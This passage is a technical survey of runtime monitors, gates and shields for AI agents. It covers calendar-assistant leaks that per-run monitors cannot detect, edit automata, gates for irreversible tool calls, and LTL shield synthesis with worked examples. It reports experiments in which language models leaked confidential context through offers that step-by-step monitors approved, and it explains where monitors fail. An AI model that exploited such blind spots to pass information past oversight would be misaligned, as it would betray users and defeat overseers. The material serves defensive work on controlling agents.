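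An assistant that schedules meetings can break such a rule without doing anything visibly wrong. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user allows the assistant to reveal when they are free, but not why they are busy. The assistant offers slot 10 when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when that same busy slot is a confidential interview. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both cases, so each offer is fine on its own, but the choice between them depends on why the user is busy.

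Pandey and colleagues state the rule for any two runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low is the declared purpose and other non-sensitive input, hi is the sensitive context, and D extracts the part of that context that the purpose allows the assistant to use. The output is obs, and α keeps the output features that matter to the policy, such as which slots the assistant offers. Any run satisfies the rule when compared with itself, so a monitor that judges one run at a time can't flag any run without raising a false alarm.

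The proof is short because it follows largely from the definition of a false alarm, but it means in practice that a more capable judge doesn't help. Pandey and colleagues showed nine language models the calendar runs one step at a time. Eight approved every step in all 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in three trials, but it also blocked one in a harmless control. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the pair in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17. Agents don't necessarily leak in this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't in 80 trials.

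A designer who wants to prevent such leaks must accept some drawback. One option is a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce on single runs, such as the secret-file rule, but it would also block some harmless messages.

A monitor can also compare runs. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) describes a monitor that compares the observed run with others it constructs, using functions supplied with the specification. For the calendar, such a function would have to produce the offer the assistant would have made for a different reason, which probably means running the model a second time. Model outputs also vary at random, so a difference between two runs doesn't prove a leak.

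The third option is to change the information the program receives. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) considers a directory containing a file whose existence is secret. A program complies if it behaves exactly as it would without the file. No execution monitor can enforce this rule, but rewriting the program before it runs can, by making every directory listing omit the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the rest can no longer react to it, so nobody has to determine which programs would have complied. This seems the best choice for the calendar, because an assistant that receives only free and busy times can still find a slot.

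### What the monitor can compute, and what its own response breaks

Schneider's three conditions don't require an algorithm that can decide p for every finite run. Hamlen and colleagues add this as a fourth condition, which they credit to Viswanathan.

Without this condition, even some liveness rules would qualify, such as the rule that a program must eventually halt. In Hamlen and colleagues' model, the monitor has access to the program's text, so p could be "this program always halts". This test gives the same answer at every step and rejects a non-compliant program at the first one, so it meets the first three conditions. But Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

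With the fourth condition added, the policies are exactly those whose violations can be found by searching a program's possible finite runs one by one. The search stops when it finds a bad run, and never ends if the program complies. A monitor can therefore enforce rules that no advance check can decide. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever overwrite a disk's boot sector, but a monitor can stop a program when it tries to.

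According to Hamlen and colleagues, even these four conditions admit rules that a monitor can't enforce, because they leave out the effects of the monitor's own actions. If a rule says that a program must perform some action before it terminates, a monitor that terminates the program can itself break the rule. Similarly, a reset can't enforce the rule that the syringe pump's motor must never stop in the middle of a dose.

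A monitor can also detect a violation too late. Hamlen and colleagues imagine a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back by force. A program announces when it has finished, and the service then lends the resource to the next program. If the announcement is false, a monitor detects this only when the first program uses the resource again, and by then two programs may have it. The monitor can enforce "no use after release" in that it recognises every violation, but it can't stop two programs from having the resource at once, which the rule was meant to prevent. Hamlen and colleagues therefore count a policy as enforceable by monitoring only if it meets the four conditions and a program rewriter could also enforce it. The second requirement covers the behaviour of the program and the monitor together.

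### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, give the monitor more options. They treat it as a device that receives the sequence of actions a program attempts and outputs the sequence that takes effect. Two requirements define success:

- **Soundness:** the output always obeys the rule.
- **Transparency:** if the input already obeys the rule, the output is equivalent to it. In the strict version, the two are identical.

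Under the strict version of enforcement, a monitor that can only accept an action or halt the program can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property, an algorithm can decide whether a finite run obeys it, and it allows the program to do nothing. This confirms Schneider's limit for monitors that halt.

When a program attempts an action, an edit automaton can suppress it or first insert another action into the output. It accepts an action by inserting a copy and suppressing the original. It can therefore hold back a suspicious sequence of actions while the program runs as if they had taken effect, then release the whole sequence once it turns out to be allowed. Databases treat transactions in a similar way.

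Take the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, and suppose that one confirmation settles all payments still pending. This is a liveness property, but an edit automaton can still enforce it:

| Program attempts | Takes effect now | Still held back |
|---|---|---|
| read_invoice | read_invoice | nothing |
| pay | nothing | pay |
| read_mail | nothing | pay, read_mail |
| confirm | pay, read_mail, confirm | nothing |

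If the confirmation never comes, only read_invoice takes effect, and the output obeys the rule. If it comes, the output equals the input. The automaton has to hold back read_mail too, because strict transparency requires the output to keep the original order. Under a looser equivalence, it could let read_mail through immediately.

The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run obeys a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings obey it. The automaton releases the actions it has held back each time the run reaches such a beginning. If the run obeys the property, this happens infinitely often, so every action is eventually released. Otherwise it happens only finitely often, and the output ends at the last beginning that obeyed the property. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties. Apart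 from one corner case, they are the only properties edit automata can enforce under strict transparency.

The payment rule stops being a renewal property if each payment needs its own confirmation. A program could then run pay₁, pay₂, confirm₁, pay₃, confirm₂, pay₄, confirm₃ and so on forever. It confirms every payment, but from the first payment onward at least one is always pending. The automaton can therefore never release any of the run's actions, even though the run obeys the rule. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point about programs that open and close several resources.

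They also name a more practical limit. A monitor can't simulate sending an email and then wait for the reply, because an action that needs an outside system has to take effect before the program can see its result. Kairos can stage file writes because it controls the copy of the files that the agent sees, but no monitor can stage a bank's response. If the agent needs the bank's receipt before it can confirm a payment, an edit automaton that holds back the payment until the agent confirms it would cause a deadlock.

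Edit automata are also harder to combine than monitors that halt. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) notes that when one automaton edits another's output, it may insert actions that break the other's rule.

### Tool calls that nobody can take back

A gate for an AI agent often can't delay an action, because the agent needs the result to continue. Ray (2026) asks in *What Can Be Enforced?* which rules remain enforceable if the gate has to decide on each action immediately and can't reverse it afterward. The gate has access to the actions that have taken effect so far and the agent's current proposal. It may allow the proposal, block it or substitute another action. A blocked action has no effect on the outside world, and the agent may then propose something else.

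The gate must be sound, and it must be transparent at every step, meaning that if the agent proposes a lawful trace, each action takes effect unchanged when the agent proposes it. Ray also assumes that the gate has an oracle that correctly answers a fixed set of questions about each action, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list. This assumption excludes rules that depend on a fallible judge's reading of a text.

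The gate keeps its records in a register machine. This is a finite-state machine with a few extra registers for data, such as a user's name, and with counters. Under these assumptions, a gate can enforce a policy that permits at least one trace if and only if

- the policy is a safety property, and
- the gate's type of register machine can recognise the policy's good prefixes, which are the finite traces that still have a lawful continuation.

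One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the recognising machine alongside the agent. When the agent proposes an action, the gate checks whether the trace would still be a good prefix with that action added. If so, it allows the action and updates the machine. Otherwise it blocks the action and leaves the machine as it was. The actions that take effect therefore never form a bad prefix, which is all a safety property requires. Every prefix of a lawful trace is good, so the gate never interferes with a lawful trace.

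For the other direction, suppose that a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace x breaks the policy without containing a bad prefix, so every finite prefix of x is also the start of some lawful trace. If the agent proposes x one action at a time, transparency requires the gate to allow each action, because the actions so far could still continue as a lawful trace. The gate therefore allows all of x, which contradicts the assumption that it enforces the policy.

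That leaves the second condition, that a register machine can recognise the good prefixes. The gate can serve as this machine, accepting a finite trace if it allows every action in the trace. Transparency ensures that it accepts every good prefix, and soundness ensures that it rejects any other trace at the action that makes the trace bad.

The argument about x needs a small correction. Ray calls a gate sound if the actions that take effect never contain a bad prefix. Since x has no bad prefix, a gate could let it through and still be sound. By this definition, a gate that allows everything would enforce the payment rule, which has no bad prefixes. The theorem holds if soundness instead means that every infinite trace that takes effect obeys the policy, which is closer to Ligatti and colleagues' definition. The two definitions agree for safety properties.

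A transparent gate can't enforce the payment rule. Suppose the agent's first proposal is a payment. The agent may go on to confirm it, which would be lawful, so the gate has to allow the payment. But the agent may instead read files forever and never confirm. The money has already gone by then, and blocking further actions can't produce a confirmation. Substitution doesn't help either, because replacing the payment with something different alters a lawful trace, and replacing it with an equivalent payment leaves the same problem. Ray proves that neither substitution nor random decisions enlarge the class of enforceable policies.

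The edit automaton can enforce the same rule because it may delay the payment. Bauer and colleagues had already considered monitors that must let each lawful action through as soon as the program attempts it. They proved that under this requirement even edit automata enforce only safety properties, if the program can attempt any sequence of actions.

Their result also suggests that the limit need not apply when something restricts the program's possible runs. If every run ends with a stop signal that the monitor sees, the monitor can insert a missing action just before the end. An agent's harness could send such a signal when a session closes, and the monitor could then confirm any pending payment itself. This works only if the monitor has the authority to confirm payments and if a confirmation still serves its purpose when it doesn't come from the agent.

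It is usually simpler to require confirmation before payment instead of after. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it with one bit of memory if a single confirmation unlocks all later payments. But the gate also blocks agents that would have paid first and confirmed afterward.

### Rules about amounts and recipients

Schneider allowed his automata infinitely many states but expected that real policies would need only a modest amount of memory. This is less obvious for tool calls, because the data they carry has no fixed limit. An agent can send money to any number of recipients, in any amount. The secret-file machine needs only three states because it checks only whether a message goes outside the company. A monitor that enforces a spending cap for each recipient has to keep a running total for every recipient the agent pays.

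Ray's register machine therefore keeps a separate counter for each key, where a key can be a recipient together with a date. Suppose the cap is $500 per recipient per day. The agent sends $300 to Ana and $150 to Ben, which brings their counters to 300 and 150. It then proposes another $250 for Ana. Her total would be $550, so the gate blocks the transfer and leaves her counter at 300. A transfer of $200 to her would still go through. Each new date creates new keys, so counters never need to decrease, but the gate needs a trustworthy clock to supply the date.

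Enforcing such a policy is easy because the gate only evaluates one transition per action, but checking the policy in advance can be much harder. A designer might want to know whether a set of rules ever forbids anything, since a rule that can never fire is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this in general if the policy language has two counters that can be incremented, decremented and tested for zero.

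The proof encodes the halting problem as a policy. A Minsky machine is a simple computer with two counters and a list of instructions, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary one ever halts. Ray builds a policy whose state consists of the machine's current instruction and its two counters. The agent has two actions, "tick" and "safe". Each tick carries out one instruction, and reaching the halt instruction violates the policy. The policy therefore forbids something exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that could detect policies that never forbid anything would also solve the halting problem. The "safe" action moves the policy to a state in which everything is allowed forever, so the policy always permits something, and only the question of whether it ever forbids anything is undecidable.

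Whether a policy ever forbids anything becomes decidable if the policy language is more limited. In Ray's restricted version, counters never go down, a rule may compare a counter only with a fixed number, and an action that names one key may read or change only that key's records. The language also allows a fixed set of overall counters, under the same limits. An algorithm can then decide the question using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the policy, though it may take exponential time.

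This is possible for two reasons. First, a counter above its cap can never return below it, so all values above the cap are equivalent. For a cap of 500, the algorithm has to distinguish only the values from 0 to 500 and "more than 500". Second, the keys don't affect one another. If some sequence of actions exceeds Ana's cap, the actions that concern Ana exceed it on their own, so the algorithm can examine a single recipient instead of unboundedly many. The number of situations to search is therefore finite, though possibly enormous.

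The restricted language covers many rules that a company would want for an agent. Besides spending caps, Ray lists rate limits, a requirement to authenticate before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked permission. The language can't express the rule that a customer's refunds must never exceed their payments, because that rule compares two counters. A gate can still enforce the refund rule on every call, but the designer can no longer rely on Ray's algorithm to check the policy for rules that never fire.

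## How does a shield computed from an LTL specification work?

A gate like the one Ray describes blocks an action only if the run could not lawfully continue after it. That can be too late, because how a run continues depends on the environment as well as the agent. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car breaks no rule until it goes over the edge, but at some point before the edge, braking no longer helps. A shield makes the car slow down before that point. The shield's designer needs a model of how the car brakes to locate the point, and this model is part of the environment abstraction.

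### From a formula to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They assume the agent's environment is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. The shield's designer doesn't need to know these probabilities, but does need two finite-state machines, one for the rule and one for the environment.

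At each step, both machines read an action and a label, which describes the part of the environment's state that matters for the rule, such as the water level in a tank. Like the secret-file machine, the machine for the rule enters a violation state when the trace becomes a bad prefix. *Shielded Analysis* (2026) notes that safety formulas of the form "always ψ" translate mechanically into such machines. The abstraction, which is the machine for the environment, enters a failure state if the environment does something the designer has ruled out. It must allow everything the environment can do, though it may also allow behaviour that never happens.

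The running example of Alshiekh and colleagues is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. For closing, the rule about the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The flow rates belong to the abstraction. The construction then has four steps:

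1. Pair the states of the rule machine with the states of the abstraction. For the tank this gives 602 pairs, after merging those in which the outcome is already settled.
2. Treat the pairs as positions in a game. In each round the environment chooses a label l, the agent chooses an action a, and the position changes from g to δ(g, l, a). The agent loses if the rule machine reaches its violation state while the environment has kept to the abstraction. If the environment departs from the abstraction, the agent wins automatically.
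3. Solve the game backwards. Let W₀ be the set of all positions that are not violations, and compute
   Wᵢ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wᵢ : for every l there is an a with δ(g, l, a) ∈ Wᵢ}
   until a pass removes nothing. The remaining positions form the winning region W.
4. In position g, after label l, allow exactly those actions a for which δ(g, l, a) lies in W.

The third step always ends, because the game is finite and every pass except the last removes at least one position.

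The tank's shield enforces two limits that don't appear in the specification. It doesn't let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve then has to stay open for three seconds, in which up to 6 litres may flow in while nothing flows out, and the level has to stay below 100. It also doesn't let the agent close the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because 3 litres may flow out before the agent can open it again.

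### A game with remote sessions

Suppose that an agent maintains servers through remote sessions and may hold up to three at once. The user can revoke its access at any moment. The agent must then close all its sessions within two steps, and it can close only one per step. In LTL the rules are

G(sessions ≤ 3) ∧ G(revoke → X(sessions = 0))

where "sessions" is the number open at the end of a step. The user moves first in each step, so the agent's action in the step of the revocation is already the first of the two.

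In the abstraction, sessions open and close only at the agent's request, a request to close always succeeds, and a revocation is final. After a revocation, the servers refuse new sessions, so trying to open one has the same effect as waiting.

The game has ten positions:

- A0, A1, A2 and A3: the agent has access and holds that number of sessions.
- R0, R1, R2 and R3: the user has revoked access, the agent holds that number of sessions, and one step remains.
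- *Done*: the two steps are over and no session is open.
- *Violation*: the agent has opened a fourth session, or a session is still open after the two steps.

The backward iteration starts with every position except *Violation*.

| Pass | Removes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R2, R3 | The agent can close only one session in the remaining step, so at least one stays open too long |
| 2 | A3 | If the user revokes access now, the agent can reach only R2 by closing a session or R3 by waiting, and pass 1 removed both |
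| 3 | Nothing | From A2, the agent can respond to a revocation by closing one session, which leads to R1, and then close the other |

A3 survives the first pass because R2 and R3 are still in the set when that pass begins. The winning region is A0, A1, A2, R0, R1 and *Done*, and the shield allows the following actions while the agent has access at the start of the step:

| Position | User does not revoke | User revokes |
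|---|---|---|
| A0 | open, wait | wait |
| A1 | open, close, wait | close, wait |
| A2 | close, wait | close |

In R1 the agent must close its last session. In A2 it may not open a third session, although the specification explicitly permits three and the run would break no rule if the user never revoked access. Computing this shield shows the designer that the two rules together allow only two sessions.

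The result assumes that a request to close always succeeds. If one request may fail after a revocation, an agent with two sessions might still have one open after two steps, so the limit drops to one. If any request may fail, the shield forbids the agent from opening any sessions, which is safe but prevents the agent from doing its job.

### Listing the safe actions or correcting the chosen one

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the agent's decision. A preemptive shield comes before it and gives the agent the list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield comes after it, lets safe actions through, and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. If the agent in A2 wants to open a third session, a post-posed shield must replace that action with either closing a session or waiting.

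Both substitutes are safe, but closing a session might interrupt useful work. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranking of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. It picks an action outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) instead choose the safe control input closest to the proposed one. They call the choice of the best substitute an open problem.

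A post-posed shield also works with an agent that has finished training and doesn't know about the shield. If the agent is still learning when the shield replaces an unsafe action, its designer can either penalize the agent for that action or give it the reward for the substitute. With the second option, the agent may learn to choose unsafe actions because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Even with penalties, Alshiekh and colleagues can't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

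*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a two-player version of Snake. Shielded agents performed better during training. In most experiments, however, their policies were less safe once the shield was removed than policies learned without a shield, even when the agents had been penalized for blocked actions.

### Minimum interference

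A shield that forced the agent to wait forever would satisfy many safety rules. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore also require minimum interference, which means that the shield forbids an action only if that action could endanger safety. More precisely, they prove that whenever the shield blocks an action, there is an environment, consistent with the history so far and the abstraction, in which the action would lead to a violation with non-zero probability whatever the agent did afterward.

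The proof constructs such an environment by giving a positive probability to everything the abstraction allows. The shield blocks an action only if it leads out of the winning region, into states where the environment can force a violation. Because the rule is a safety property, the violation happens after finitely many steps, each with a positive probability. In the session game, such an environment could be a user who has a 1% chance of revoking access at every step. If the agent opened a third session, there would be a 1% chance that the user revoked access in the next step, in which case the agent couldn't close all three in time.

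Minimum interference is weaker than transparency because the shield also alters lawful runs, such as one with three sessions and no revocation. It also depends on the abstraction, because a coarse one allows many behaviors that never occur in reality, and the shield then blocks harmless actions to guard against them.

Corsi and colleagues note that, for a given safety rule and model, each state has only one most permissive list of safe actions. Two minimally interfering shields can therefore differ only in which safe actions they substitute for unsafe ones. Liveness rules generally have no such list. For example, an agent that must eventually send a report may put it off at any one step, but not at every step.

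### What the experiments tested

Alshiekh and colleagues compared learning with and without a shield in five environments:

| Environment | Rules | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | Don't crash; don't stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps | 2 s | Only unshielded robots broke the rules |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | Don't crash into walls or the opponent | 0.6 s | Only unshielded robots broke the rule |
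| Simulated car driving around a block | Don't hit a wall | 2 s | The shielded car never crashed; the unshielded one still did at the end of training |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface with enough oxygen and no rescued divers | Not given | No violations with the shield and no change in performance |
| Water tank | The rules given above | Under 1 s | Both reached an optimal policy, the shielded agents much sooner |

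Shielded robots tended to learn faster, partly because they could update several estimates in one step. If a robot ranked three actions and all were unsafe, it could update its estimates for all three and for the action the shield substituted. On the larger grid, only the robot that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties found the optimal path.

The shields had very good information in these experiments. On the grids, the abstraction was exact. In Seaquest, the shield read its inputs from the simulator's internal state, while the agent saw only the screen. The results therefore support the construction, but they don't show how well a shield works with a wrong abstraction or poor sensors.

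### Earlier shields for finished hardware

In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues had already attached shields to hardware designs that were too complex to verify. A chip has to produce an output in every clock cycle, so their shield can't halt the chip, as Schneider's monitor would, or hold back actions, as an edit automaton can. It has to replace a wrong output at once, without knowing the next input.

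Bloem and colleagues use the example of a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green must not pass directly from one road to the other. In a test, they planted a rare bug that switched green straight from the farm road to the highway. The shield showed red on both roads for one step and then let the highway turn green.

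The shield could also have kept the farm road green for that step, but it would then have had to correct the next output too. A wrong output doesn't show which correct output the design should have produced, so the shield tracks every possibility and counts a second violation only if the next output fits none of them.

Bloem and colleagues call a shield k-stabilizing if it deviates from the design for at most k consecutive steps after a violation. If the design commits a second violation during this recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its output close to the design's. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) reports that Wu and colleagues criticized such shields for being unable to handle bursts of errors. Wu and colleagues proposed a shield that instead minimizes the deviation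 at every step. Bloem and colleagues had also described a variant that has no fail-safe mode and restarts the recovery period after each violation, but such a shield is less likely to exist.

For some rules, no k is large enough. Suppose a design has to choose one of two modes in the first step and keep it forever, but its first output fits neither. The shield has to pick one. If the design then follows the other, the shield has to replace its output in every later step because of that single mistake.

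Tracking the possibilities also takes a lot of computation. Solving a safety game takes time proportional to its number of positions and transitions, but here the number of positions can grow exponentially with the size of the rule machine. For a controller that shares a data bus between several components, Bloem and colleagues needed 0.1 seconds to compute a shield for one property and 242 seconds for one set of four properties. Three other sets ran for more than an hour without producing a result. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this problem because they continue from the action that was carried out, regardless of what the agent had intended.

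### What the guarantee assumes

The correctness proof assumes that the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, the game is finite, and the shield observes the labels correctly. If the environment violates the abstraction, the shield allows every action from then on, because the construction counts this case as a win for the agent.

A designer can reduce this risk by making the abstraction pessimistic. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which keeps only the features that matter for safety and replaces chance with an opponent who always picks the worst outcome. The remote-session game treats the user as such an opponent. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers environments whose probabilities are uncertain, and proves its shields sound against every adversary the model permits. Both approaches still depend on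 the designer to include every possible outcome.

Even a finite game can be too large to solve, because the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the state and the action, as Könighofer and colleagues point out. Their online shield examines only the situations the agent could reach soon, and it does this while the agent is still carrying out its previous action, such as a robot driving down a corridor. For each action, the shield computes the risk of a violation within the next k steps, and it blocks actions that are too risky compared with the safest one. This method can handle larger environments, but it no longer provides a guarantee for the rest of the run. The agent must also be able to wait, because the computation has no fixed time limit.

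*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) solves rules about position, velocity and further rates of change one level at a time, while keeping the full guarantee. It first computes the positions from which a moving object can avoid the walls, then considers velocities only for those positions. This gives the same result as solving all levels at once, but in the worst case the lower levels exclude nothing and the method saves no work.

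*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) avoids the infinite game that rules about numbers seem to require, provided the rule depends only on whether certain comparisons are true. In the paper's example, the environment sends a number x and the system answers with a number y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is at least 10, the current y must not exceed x. If x is first 5 and then 10, the second y must be above 9 but no more than 10, so if the system proposes 11, the shield changes it to 10.

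Only three comparisons matter here: x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x. The method replaces each with a true-or-false variable, adds a formula that describes which combinations can occur, and solves the resulting finite game. A solver then finds a number that makes the required comparisons true. On 13 specifications, the method averaged 0.157 milliseconds per output, compared with 0.557 for an earlier method. Each comparison involves only values from the same step, so enforcing a limit on a running total, such as a spending cap, would need a separate counter.

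### Rules that change during a run

The specification may change while an agent is working, for instance when a user adds a restriction. A designer could compute a shield in advance for every combination of restrictions, but 400 restrictions have 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations. Computing a new shield after each change may take too long.

Corsi and colleagues compute one shield for each restriction before the run. During the run, they combine the shields for the restrictions currently in force by keeping only the actions that all of them allow. This can leave some states without any action, for example if one shield allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. The algorithm removes these states, then repeats the backward iteration to remove the states from which the agent can't avoid them. This is faster than starting from scratch because the individual shields have already excluded many transitions.

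The method was tested on a simulated robot whose shield detects obstacles only within a small square around the robot. The square was divided into cells, and each cell that might contain an obstacle counted as one restriction. Preparing the shields took between about 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the size of the cells. During the run, each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, up to five times faster than a complete recomputation. A few seconds is still slow for a robot that receives a new command every 0.1 seconds in the model.

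Another problem with the limited view is that an obstacle may appear too late for the robot to avoid it. The shield therefore treats everything beyond the square as a wall. When the robot moves, the new shield replaces the old one only if the robot's current state is safe under the new shield. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot then never hits an obstacle and always has a safe action, as long as the obstacles don't move. Some robots got stuck, which a pure safety rule allows.

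### Repairing a shield when its assumptions fail

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, deal with an environment that breaks the abstraction. They write specifications in GR(1), a fragment of LTL with the form

(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF J₁ᵉ ∧ GF J₂ᵉ ∧ …) → (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ GF J₁ˢ ∧ GF J₂ˢ ∧ …)

The left side contains assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains the system's guarantees. On each side, θ describes the initial states, ρ defines the allowed steps, and GF J means that J is true infinitely often. Solving such a game takes polynomial time, while solving one for full LTL can take doubly exponential time.

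GF J is a liveness property, so the shield can't make the agent fulfill it. But the shield does block every action after which the environment could prevent the agent from ever fulfilling the guarantee, so the agent can always still reach its goals.

One of their two test cases is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high and must be off after methane appears, since it could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both guarantees. The system of Georgescu and colleagues then pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

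1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit what has just happened. In this case it drops the assumption about water and methane.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still fulfil its guarantees. If so, it computes a new shield.
3. Otherwise the tool shows how the environment could force a violation, and the learning program weakens the guarantees until the system can fulfil them. Here the pump has to run after high water only if there is no methane.

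Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a mine where the assumption held and tested them in one where it could fail. The table gives averages over ten training runs for the learning agents. Rewards closer to zero are better, and compliance means obeying the repaired rules.

| Controller | Reward in the test | Compliance in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller for the original rules | −821 | 0% |
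| Fixed controller for the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent with a fixed shield that lets any action through when the rules conflict | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent with the repaired shield | −765 | 100% |

The repaired shield made the agent comply with little downside compared with the fixed shield. It replaced the agent's action in 19% of the steps.

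The other test used Seaquest. The specification assumed that a submerged submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test it used two once the supply had fallen to 48. The submarine almost always ran out of oxygen with a shield built for the original rate, but never with the repaired shield. To make this possible, the repair dropped the requirement to keep rescuing divers at some depths.

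Georgescu and colleagues conclude that the agent can always continue safely after a repair, but this doesn't follow from their theorem. The theorem ensures that the system could fulfil the new specification from the start of the run, not from the state it has reached under the old shield. In the test, the submarine happened to have enough oxygen when its rate of oxygen use doubled. It had 48 units left, and surfacing from the greatest depth of 92, at 4 depth units per step, takes 23 steps and thus 46 units of oxygen at the doubled rate. If the rate had doubled when 30 units were left, the old shield could already have let the submarine dive to 92, since surfacing takes only 23 units at the normal rate. No repair could then have saved it, because it would have needed 46.

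The checker also can't detect every broken assumption. To guarantee that the pump eventually clears high water, the specification has to assume that methane repeatedly disappears for at least two steps. No finite trace can violate this assumption, so the checker can only warn when no such methane-free period has occurred for a long time.

Automatic repair would be riskier against an attacker than in a mine. An attacker who can break an assumption on purpose might cause the system to weaken the guarantee that blocks the attack, so a person should probably approve any change to the guarantees.

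## Where do the guarantees of the two designs diverge?

Both designs use LTL, but at different stages. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues wrote VRASED's state machines by hand and used a model checker to check them against the formulas. Alshiekh and colleagues use an algorithm to compute the machine from the formula and the environment abstraction.

The formulas also describe different things. VRASED's formulas specify the monitor's response, requiring reset to be 1 if a certain access occurs, so a model checker can test them by examining only the circuit. A shield's formulas describe the world, such as how many sessions are open, and don't mention the shield. Whether they hold also depends on how the world behaves.

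For the remote-session rules, a designer who followed VRASED's method could write a machine that resets the agent whenever a session is still open after the deadline, and the model checker would confirm that it always does so. The check would also pass if the rules permitted 300 sessions instead of three. Only computing the shield showed that three sessions are too many.

The shield's advantage comes from solving a game against the environment, not from automatic translation alone. Xiao and colleagues also compute their machines from formulas, but they use each machine only to check the agent's next action.

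### What happens when an assumption fails

VRASED needs accurate signals but no prediction of what the malware will do, because the model checker's result covers every possible sequence of inputs to the monitor. A shield also needs accurate observations, plus a model that includes everything the environment might do next.

If VRASED's signals miss one memory access, the monitor still responds to the next one it can detect. A missed access to the key may already have exposed it, but the other rules stay in force. By contrast, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues allows every action after the environment first deviates from the abstraction.

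Xiao and colleagues handle broken assumptions more cautiously. They write each rule as a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorizations, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. The agent is responsible for its calls, their arguments and how many it makes. Tool results, user input, permissions and other agents' actions belong to the environment.

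If an event permanently breaks an assumption, the monitor blocks the event where it can and reports that the environment, not the agent, failed. For example, it can withhold a bad tool result from the agent, but this doesn't undo what the tool has done.

### When a shield is no better than a gate

A shield looks ahead because a violation may already be unavoidable before it occurs. If the rule allows no states where this happens, looking ahead makes no difference.

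Suppose that the agent can always wait, and that waiting never breaks the rule, whatever the environment does. Let W₀ again be the set of all positions that are not violations. Then for every position g in W₀ and every label l,

δ(g, l, wait) ∈ W₀

The first pass of the backward iteration therefore removes nothing, and the winning region W equals W₀. The shield allows an action a exactly when δ(g, l, a) is not a violation, just as a gate that checks only the next state would. If waiting is safe against every conceivable label, the designer doesn't need an abstraction either, and a wrong abstraction can no longer disable the monitor.

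W equals W₀ if some action is safe in each situation, even if that action isn't waiting. For example, under the rule "write a log entry in the step after every deletion", the agent can always write the entry, so every state without a violation is winning. But a gate that can only block actions can't write the entry for the agent.

Ray builds the condition into the model of a gate by treating a blocked action as a step with no external effect, so blocking never creates a bad prefix. Ray notes that this ignores a block's delay, its visibility to the agent, and any retries, memory updates or counter changes it causes. For example, an agent that keeps retrying a blocked call may use up its budget or miss a deadline.

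The argument also requires the machine to enter its violation state as soon as the trace becomes a bad prefix. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can be late. It keeps a formula for what the rest of the run must satisfy, and reports a violation only when this formula simplifies to "false". Suppose that every refund requires a later confirmation message, and that closing a case forbids all further messages. If the agent issues a refund and closes the case before confirming it, the remaining formula is impossible to satisfy, but a simple rewriting procedure may not simplify it to "false".

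The secret-file rule meets the condition. If the assistant waits in *clean* or *exposed*, the machine stays in that state. Both states are winning, so a shield makes the same decisions as the three-state gate.

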